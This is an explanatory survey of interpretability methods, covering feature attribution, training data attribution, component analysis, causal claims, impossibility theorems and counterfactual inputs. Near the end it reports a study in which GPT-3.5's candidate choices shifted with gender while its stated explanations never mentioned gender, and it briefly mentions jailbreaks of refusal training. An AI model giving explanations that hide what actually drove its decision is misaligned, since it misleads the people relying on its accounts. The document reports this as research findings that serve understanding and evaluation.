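# Data-centric and architecture-centric methods for understanding neural networks: what each can establish

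## How do data-centric and architecture-centric methods differ?

Interpretability is the study of why neural networks produce the outputs they do. A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers write the arithmetic, but the numbers that govern it, called weights, are learned from examples, and a large model has billions of them. Reading the program therefore explains very little about any particular output. Researchers have developed two broad families of methods that explain more. Data-centric methods explain a network's behaviour by the input it received or the examples it learned from. Architecture-centric methods explain it by the network's own parts, such as its layers, attention heads and the vectors it computes on the way to an output.

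### How a transformer predicts a word

Much of this research concerns language models, most of which are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. It gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, with the rest spread over all other possible continuations.

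During training, such a model processes a large body of text and predicts each next word, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the words that actually followed more probable. When the trained model is used, the weights stay fixed and the model computes an output for each new input.

To process the sentence, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and its position. From then on there is one running vector per token. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both read the residual stream and add their results to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

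h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attn<sub>ℓ</sub>(h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>) + MLP<sub>ℓ</sub>(h′<sub>ℓ</sub>)

where h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h′<sub>ℓ</sub> is the stream after the attention heads have added their output. Every step is an addition, so the final vector equals the initial one plus everything that any component added along the way. That is why it makes sense to ask how much each component contributed. The vector that the model has computed for an input at a given layer is its representation of the input at that layer.

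An MLP block works on each token's vector separately. Only attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes how much to draw from that position and each earlier one, then adds the resulting mixture to the stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It predicts the next word by converting the vector at the last token, "to", into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converting the scores into probabilities. "Mary" appears a dozen tokens earlier, so some attention heads must carry information about the name to the last token.

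Many interpretability methods also use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the computation changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every number, so gradients take little compute. Training uses them to adjust the weights, and a researcher can use them to find how sensitive the score for "Mary" is to the vector for "John" or to the output of one head. But a gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can be near zero even when a large change would affect the output. Similarly, turning the dial slightly on a heater at full power may not change the room's temperature, although switching the heater off would.

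### Two meanings of "data"

"Data" can mean the input at run time or the training set, and the literature does not use "data-centric" consistently. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the label only for work on training examples. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), who built a dashboard to explain a diabetes prediction model to doctors and nurses, do the same in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*. They classify SHAP as "model-centric". SHAP is a popular method that scores the parts of an input, such as a patient's glucose level or a word in a prompt, so it is data-centric in the broader sense that covers both meanings of "data".

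Studying the input requires different experiments from studying the training set. Deleting "John" from the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects one output. Deleting texts from the training set and training again produces a different model, which may behave differently on every prompt. So a finding that the second "John" matters to the prediction is no evidence about which training texts led the model to use it. People sometimes call feature attribution a "training-data method", which makes it easy to confuse the two questions.

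### Four questions about one prediction

Suppose a researcher wants to explain why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". She could use feature attribution to score each word of the prompt by how much it mattered to the prediction. The second "John" might score high and "store" low. She could instead construct a counterfactual input by changing a chosen part of the prompt to see whether the prediction changes. If she replaces the second "John" with "Mary", a model that handles these sentences properly should now predict "John". Replacing "store" with "park" should barely affect the prediction.

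Researchers use training data attribution to find which training texts raised the probability of "Mary" here. They might be stories about people handing each other drinks, or texts on quite different subjects in which names recur. Architecture-centric researchers look for the heads and layers that carry the prediction, and for this task Wang and colleagues identified a group of 26 attention heads. Both answers can be correct. The second "John" might matter because certain heads detect the repetition, and those heads might have formed because of certain texts.

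Explanations in terms of heads require the model's weights, and explanations in terms of words often require more than a chat window. One way to score the words in the prompt is to delete each word in turn and record how the probability of "Mary" changes, which requires querying the model and seeing its probabilities. Another is to take the gradient of the output with respect to each word's vector, which requires the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts gradients under "white-box" access, the most complete level, and even the log-probabilities of outputs under an intermediate "grey-box" level. Both methods give a score per word, so a reader cannot tell from the scores how much access the researcher needed.

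Someone with full access to a model's weights may still lack access to its training data, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes as "outside-the-box" access. An influence function requires both the weights and the training data, since it uses gradients to estimate what would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that outside parties often get only black-box access to frontier systems, at the developer's discretion. For those models, they are mostly limited to editing inputs and observing outputs, even if a different kind of explanation would be more useful.

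### Association, causal effect and mechanism

The choice between data and architecture determines what an explanation refers to, but not how strong it is. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to separate kinds of evidence, and illustrate it with a model that refuses some requests.

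The weakest claim is an association. For example, refusal is decodable from a layer if a researcher can predict from that layer's representations whether the model will refuse. Decodability doesn't show that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses this information. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the representations and the refusal.

Showing a causal effect requires an intervention. The researcher replaces the representation with another value, lets the rest of the computation run, and finds that the refusal rate changes. This rules out the common-cause explanation, but it shows only that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a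 model's safety training).

Pearl's ladder has a further rung for counterfactuals about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it didn't refuse. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, seems much less concerned, because researchers have complete control over a network's computation and can rerun it. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Anyone with the weights can rerun one prompt with one specified edit and see the result. The effect of edits nobody has run remains uncertain, as does whether the edited numbers represent the concept the researcher has in mind.

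Mueller defines a mechanism as the causal chain that leads from cause to effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give the example of induction heads. Given the text "ABABA", these attention heads look for an earlier "A" and attend to the token after it, which allows the model to predict "B". This explains more than the finding that removing those heads hurts the prediction, but a full account from input to output would also have to include how the model recognises a repeating pattern. Some researchers accept only such end-to-end accounts as mechanistic, a standard that most early work in the field does not meet.

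Architecture-centric methods don't automatically support stronger claims than data-centric ones. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a representation, is architecture-centric but yields only an association, while a well-chosen edit to the prompt is data-centric and yields a causal effect. But data-centric methods don't reveal the steps that make up a mechanism. Editing inputs can show only that the second "John" affects the output, and retraining can show only that a set of texts did. Barez and colleagues accordingly require mechanistic work to engage with the model's internals and to support its causal claims by intervention. The word "mechanistic" in a paper's title is a poor guide to whether it meets this standard, because Saphra and Wiegreffe found the term used for any inspection of a model's internals, for the output of a particular research community, and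 even for interpretability as a whole.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

The most common causal test is to remove something and see whether the output changes. This test can fail badly when there is redundancy, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the output, so removing one changes nothing. Suppose two switches are connected to one lamp in parallel, so that either switch alone keeps it lit, and both are on. Turning off just one switch leaves the lamp lit, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither does anything, even though turning off both puts the lamp out.

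Redundancy can affect any of the methods. A film review that calls the plot "dull and tedious" still reads as negative if either adjective is removed. If the training set contains two near-identical texts, dropping one may make little difference. Wang and colleagues found a variant of this among the components of GPT-2 small, where certain "backup" heads start copying the name to the output when the researchers knock out the heads that normally do so. Removing a backup head alone would suggest that it has no role, and removing a main head would understate that head's importance, because the backup partly compensates.

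*Representation in large language models* (2025) calls redundancy ubiquitous in both biological and artificial neural networks. Mueller also considers it very common, though with a caveat. As of 2024, researchers had documented backups in language models, but nobody had shown a set of components in a large model that all act at once and are each sufficient alone, like the two parallel switches. More often, the effects of several components add up, so removing any one component measurably changes the output. If removing a head changes the output, the head had an effect, but an unchanged output doesn't show that the head was idle, because something else may have compensated for its removal.

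Researchers could address this by removing components in combination, but 144 heads have about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> possible subsets. Mueller suggests some options that need fewer tests. Researchers can remove the components they have already found and look for new ones that then become important. They can also activate a component that is normally inactive on some input and check whether the behaviour appears. In the lamp example, this means starting with both switches off and turning on just one.

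### One family of methods or several?

Words, training texts and heads all raise the same difficulty, which suggests that the methods may have more in common than their separate literatures imply. Zhang and colleagues argue that feature attribution, data attribution (their name for training data attribution) and component attribution all solve the same problem, which is how to score each thing that might have influenced a model's output. The methods differ in what they score, but they largely share three techniques for computing the scores.

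| Technique | Scores for input features | Scores for training examples | Scores for components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation: change something and measure the effect | Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square | Leave-one-out retrains the model without one example | Causal tracing corrupts a run, then restores one component's original activity |
| Gradients: estimate the effect from sensitivities | Plain gradients give the output's sensitivity to each pixel or word | Influence functions estimate the result of leave-one-out without retraining | Attribution patching estimates the result of swapping in a component's activity from another run |
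| Linear approximation: fit a weighted sum and use its weights as scores | LIME fits the sum to versions of the input with parts missing | Datamodels fit it to models trained on subsets of the data | COAR fits it to the effects of disabling sets of components |

The three kinds of attribution also share techniques. One response to redundancy is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a participant's effect over all possible subsets of the other participants. It would give each of the two parallel switches half the credit for the lamp. Researchers have used it for input features, training examples and neurons, and have had to approximate it in each case because there are so many subsets. Zhang and colleagues also look for ideas that could be carried over from one kind of attribution to another. For instance, they list methods that use second-order gradients (how the sensitivities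 themselves change) for input features and training data, but none for components. They also cite earlier work showing that eight well-known feature attribution methods all approximate the model near one input with a simpler function, and differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure error. They hypothesize that something similar might hold for the other two kinds of attribution.

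Zhang and colleagues themselves set out the opposing view, that these fields have different aims and will do better apart. Data attribution developed alongside practical problems such as choosing training data, so the natural comparison is with other ways of selecting data. Component attribution belongs to an effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside models, and one can compare it with pruning, which removes parts a model doesn't need. The history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly supports this view. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined it to distinguish the analysis of circuits (groups of connected components that produce a behaviour) from saliency methods, which score the pixels of an image and were attracting growing scepticism at the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also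 defines the field in a way that separates it from other kinds of interpretability. One of its conditions, spelled out in the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), is that an explanation must identify a step-by-step causal chain.

Zhang and colleagues reply that their view and this one are not strongly opposed, because fields can borrow techniques and still keep their own aims. They concede that three techniques don't cover everything. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a small number of active units, fall outside the scheme.

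The unified view seems right about scores, although the same technique can be easy to apply in one column of the table and impractical in another, because deleting a word takes one more run of the model while deleting a training example takes a whole new training run. The view is much less convincing about mechanisms. A list of 144 scores, one per head, could be accurate and still not show which heads act on which others or what information passes between them. Reverse-engineering the model requires those details, and borrowing techniques from another column won't provide them.

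Even so, researchers have begun to combine the fields. Barez and colleagues do not count training data attribution as mechanistic, because it ignores internal computation, but they observe that studies increasingly combine it with work on internals. Researchers analyse the model to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) goes further by tracing components to the training examples that shaped them, then intervening on those examples to see whether the components form differently.

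## What does a feature attribution score tell us?

Feature attribution scores the parts of an input (input features), such as the words of a prompt, the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application. Every score depends on a comparison. To work out what a word contributed, a researcher has to compare the prompt with an alternative, such as the same prompt without the word. The methods differ mainly in which alternatives they use and how they combine the results. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works and concluded that every method involves such choices.

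### Five ways to compute a score

Occlusion removes one part of the input and measures how far the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across an image and monitored the classifier's output, to find out whether it was using the object or only the surroundings. The score for a region is the original output minus the output with the region covered, so each region takes one model run. The prompt about Mary and John would need 14 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each of its 13 words. The scores also depend on the size of the removed part. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good trade-off between sharp and smooth maps.

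A plain gradient score is the gradient of the output with respect to one input feature. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for all features. Researchers often multiply each gradient by the feature's value, because in a linear model this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. But in other models the output can level off as a feature increases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, although lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

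Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the word vectors. For an input x and a baseline x′, input feature i gets the score

(x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub> at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

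The formula averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by how far the input feature has moved. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed to compute the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, and at up to 1,000 for a translation model. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the computed scores come close to this total and using more points if they don't.

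For Shapley values, let v(S) be the output when only the input features in S are present, out of n in total. The average effect of input feature i over all subsets of the others is then

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The same number results from adding the input features one at a time, recording how much the output changes when i arrives, and averaging over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs 2<sup>n</sup> subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 input features and over a billion for 30. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's expected output given the input features in S. Their Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores together by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs for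 a sample of subsets.

Most models can't run with a field missing, so SHAP needs a rule for filling in missing values. A common rule draws them from training examples without considering how the fields relate, which can produce a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. Drawing only values that fit the known fields avoids such cases, but it can give credit to a field the model doesn't use if that field is correlated with one it does. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two rules are equivalent only when the fields are independent.

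*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simpler model. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts removed, runs the model being explained on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights of that sum are the scores, and a limit on how many can be non-zero keeps the explanation short. With 5,000 copies, explaining a random forest's prediction took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. The fit can be poor if the model is far from linear even near the input, although researchers can measure how good the fit is. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of patches would not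 show that it is responding to the colour of the whole image.

### Why the methods disagree

Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values using the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, the output is 1. It would be 0 if either number were 0. The scores from the other methods are also easy to work out for this example.

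| Method | What it computes | Model runs | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop in output on removing one input feature | One per input feature, plus one | 1 and 1 |
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity to a tiny change | One forward and one backward | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average sensitivity on the way from the baseline, times the distance | Usually 20 to 300, forward and backward | 1 and 0 |
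| Shapley value | Average effect over all subsets of the others | 2<sup>n</sup> if exact, fewer with sampling | ½ and ½ |
| LIME | Weights of a linear fit near the input | One per altered copy, often thousands | Equal, between ½ and 1, depending on how heavily close copies count |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. Removing either number reduces the output to 0, so occlusion gives both full credit. Slightly increasing x₂ doesn't change the output because x₁ limits it, so the gradient gives x₂ no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring Integrated Gradients to Shapley values here is somewhat subjective.

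Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are each backed by theorems that they are the only method meeting certain conditions. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that match the model's output, give nothing to absent input features, and never fall when a model changes in a way that raises an input feature's contribution. Others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved four new versions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. These theorems can't settle which method to use, because each supports its method only if one accepts its conditions. The methods also disagree widely in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations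 of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ranking, and 0 no relation).

### How a correct score can mislead

Suppose a model has learned f(x) = 3x − x² to predict how much x units of fertiliser will add to a crop's yield. The prediction rises until x = 1.5 and then falls, since too much fertiliser harms the crop. Let the baseline be 0, where the output is also 0. With only one input feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(0).

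At x = 2 the score is +2 because the predicted yield is 2 higher than with no fertiliser. The slope there is −1, so adding slightly more fertiliser would lower the prediction, even though the score is positive. At x = 3 the score is 0 because the predicted yield is the same as with no fertiliser. The amount of fertiliser still matters there, since the slope is −3 and cutting back to 2 units would raise the prediction by 2.

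The gradient gives the right direction in both cases, but it can be badly wrong about large changes. Extending the slope of −3 from x = 3 back to 0 suggests that removing the fertiliser would add 9 to the yield, when it would actually add nothing.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main result covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its own function were the whole model.

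"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output responds when one input feature varies within a distance δ of its current value. She compares two hypotheses, such as that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. She sees only the attribution scores, and can use any rule, including a partly random one, to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the lowest probability that she keeps the first hypothesis, taken over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that she rejects the first hypothesis, taken over all models for which the second is true.

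Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the scores guarantees anything better than a guess.

The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, which is usually true because a black image, for example, is far from most photographs. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, but most attribution methods describe them correctly.

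The fertiliser curve shows why the theorem holds. If we keep the curve unchanged between 1.9 and 2.1 but redraw the rest so that it starts at 5 instead of 0, the score at x = 2 becomes 2 − 5 = −3. If it starts at 2, the score is 0. The behaviour near x = 2 is the same each time, so we can't infer that behaviour from the score. A curve that rises through the same point can also score +2. Linearity extends the argument to models with many input features, because we can construct a model that depends on only one of them, and completeness then fixes that feature's score in the same way.

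The worst-case theorem allows for a function chosen to defeat the user, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that attribution scores can fail on functions that were not chosen this way. For a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that for suitable baselines the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether the scores revealed which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than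 guessing on the images.

These experiments are strong evidence against reading SHAP scores as advice about small changes. But all the questions concerned changes of about a tenth of an input feature's range, which favours local methods. The scores may still be useful for other purposes, such as comparing an applicant with a baseline applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, one can set its pixels to many random values and check whether the output changes. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for ten pixels, if the output never changes faster than the input. The test would then have over a 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%, and it would never give a false positive. By the same formula, a single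 pixel needs only five runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of input features that vary together. SHAP can take more than 20,000 runs. For the tables in the same experiments, it used 500 sampled subsets and 100 training examples, or up to 50,000 runs for one input.

### Tests with randomised networks

Before these theorems, the best-known warning about attribution came from work on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method produces the same map in either comparison, that map can't be explaining what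 the network learned.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, although its maps looked more convincing. This variant discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using any model. Results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. A bird was still visible in its maps after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost at once.

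Later work weakened the case against particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may come from the choice of images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained and an untrained network could both reasonably highlight the digit. They placed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the object from a chosen group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the check.

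In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the usual similarity measure for scoring these checks favours noisy maps, such as those from plain gradients, because two noisy maps never look alike. Randomising a layer may also leave the output largely unchanged in networks with connections that bypass that layer, in which case a faithful map should also change little. When they tested the methods by covering parts of the images instead, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, reversing the earlier ranking.

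None of these replies disputes that an explanation of a model must depend on the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, which seems about right. Researchers still use the test as a routine check, for instance on a new image model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

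### Scores for language models

A language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, so explaining a 500-token reply takes 500 sets of scores. This makes methods that need little computation attractive, such as layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for the predicted token, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this down to the input. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in each layer add up to the same total. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron's sum of 4, and that neuron's share is 8, the basic rule passes 6 and 2 back to them.

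Transformers need special rules for attention and normalisation, and some early versions left out the MLP blocks. Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP in 2024 to handle attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives an efficient form that takes one backward pass, as a plain gradient does. Each score is the input multiplied by a gradient that follows modified rules at the nonlinear steps.

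Relevance patching (RelP) uses relevance propagation to score components and find circuits. It works like attribution patching, but with propagation rules in place of ordinary gradients. Because it scores components, it belongs with the architecture-centric methods, although the arithmetic is the same as in other uses of relevance propagation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents another propagation method for components.

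Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a defect for someone who only wants to know how inputs affect outputs. It matters less to someone studying the network's internals, since the differences might be informative about them. But scores that depend on the internals don't necessarily describe them accurately.

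When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the final sentence may depend mostly on the model's own intermediate steps. The usual approach ignores these steps and adds up only the direct effects of the prompt. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) propose a method called CAGE that passes credit back through the steps. It scores each generated sentence against everything before it, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose 0.2 of the answer's credit goes to prompt sentence A and 0.8 goes to an intermediate step, whose own credit is split equally between sentences A and B. CAGE gives A a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and B the other 0.4, whereas counting only direct effects on the answer would give B nothing.

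Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For maths questions padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the fraction of relevant sentences that got roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%, but its best result was only 0.635 and most were below 0.5. The measure also relies on the assumption that the model draws evenly on the sentences a person would need, which may not be true. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. One reason for caution is that CAGE discards negative scores, so a sentence that counted against the answer disappears from the explanation.

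### Testing whether the scores are faithful

Researchers usually test scores by removing the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing those words should change the output more than removing others. CAGE also did better on these tests, in all 80 comparisons in the main results. But text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training set, so the output might change just because the input is unusual.

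A softer version keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this version is seriously flawed, because a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, compared with 18 for Integrated Gradients. The random scores got the better result for preserving the output, 0.132 against 0.089.

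Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words, and to repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. They ran it on a Llama and a Mistral model with five datasets. When they kept the high-scoring words, every method beat random scores on average, so the scores contain some information. When they removed those words, the results were much weaker. On one of the two models, Integrated Gradients tied with random scores at 0.499, and plain gradients did slightly worse.

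Most methods also had an advantage only when the expected share was above half, which is discouraging for explanations that highlight only a few words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the model needs a lot of context for the task. The test still sets word vectors to zero, so it reduces the problem of strange inputs but doesn't remove it.

### What to do with a ranking

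The most defensible use of a score is to decide what to test next. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new posts from the same collection. But LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. This led them to suspect a problem with the dataset, and they confirmed it by counting how often the word appeared. "Posting" was in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

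The scores alone would not have shown how the classifier processed the word. This is true of Integrated Gradients by design, because the method gives identical scores to any two networks with the same outputs for all inputs, even if they compute those outputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between input features or the logic a network uses.

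The score also doesn't predict what a particular edit will do. In the prompt about Mary and John, deleting the second "John", replacing it with "Mary" and replacing it with "Peter" are three different changes, and one number can't predict the effect of all of them. Checking each change takes a single run of the model, so there is little reason to rely on the score after using it to identify the word.

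## What does changing the input tell us?

The surest way to learn what an edit does is to make it and run the model again. If the edited version, or counterfactual input, differs from the original in only one property, the difference between the two outputs is the causal effect of that property on this input. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, write the effect of changing a property C from c to c′ as

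f(x with C = c′) − f(x with C = c)

and average it over many pairs to find how sensitive a model is to C in general.

Suppose a model predicts the star rating of restaurant reviews, and we want to know the effect of changing "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter". The ratings in this table are invented.

| Rest of the review | With "rude waiter" | With "friendly waiter" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great food" | 3.1 | 4.6 | +1.5 |
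| "Lovely terrace" | 2.9 | 4.1 | +1.2 |
| "Average food" | 2.2 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| "The fish made me ill" | 1.1 | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Average | | | +1.0 |

The two reviews in each pair must differ only in what they say about the waiter. Comparing "Great food, friendly waiter" (4.6) with "Average food, rude waiter" (2.2) would attribute 2.4 stars to the waiter, more than in any of the pairs, because the food changed as well. Comparing all the reviews that praise the waiter with all those that complain about the waiter has the same flaw if restaurants with good service also tend to have good food.

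### Three uses for edited inputs

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by describing the smallest change to the input that would have altered it. A patient might learn that the model would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. The aim is to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. An algorithm usually finds the change by searching for an input that is close to the original but gets a different output.

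Asking a language model which change would have altered its own answer is easier, but the reply may be wrong. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this on three tasks with only two to four fields each, such as age and education. They had seven models classify every possible combination, fewer than 2,000 per task, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each answer. When they asked for any change that would flip the answer, OpenAI's o3 always gave one that worked, but it overshot by 16% to 50% of the full range of the data. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of edits that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

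Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. But in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that larger models were much more likely to write edits that flipped their own predictions. They still recommend checking whether an edit flips the prediction, which takes one more run. That run should be in a new conversation, because the model's earlier answer could influence the new one.

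To make a minimal pair, the researcher chooses a property and changes only that, whether or not the change flips the model's decision. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the man in 26% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The swap raised the rate by 44 percentage points, but the model's explanations never mentioned gender.

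Researchers can also add edited examples, known as counterfactually augmented data, to the training set. This changes the model instead of explaining it. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik et al., 2019) tests this on a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence got 69% right, so the dataset contained clues that had nothing to do with the comparison. Human editors made such clues less useful by changing one sentence of a pair so that the correct answer changed. With 8,300 training examples, a model trained on a mix of original and edited pairs got 67.1% of edited test pairs right, compared with 55.4% for a model trained only on originals. On original test pairs, the mixed model got 73.5% right and the other got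 77.8%. Training on 500,000 original examples raised accuracy on the edited pairs only to 64.3%.

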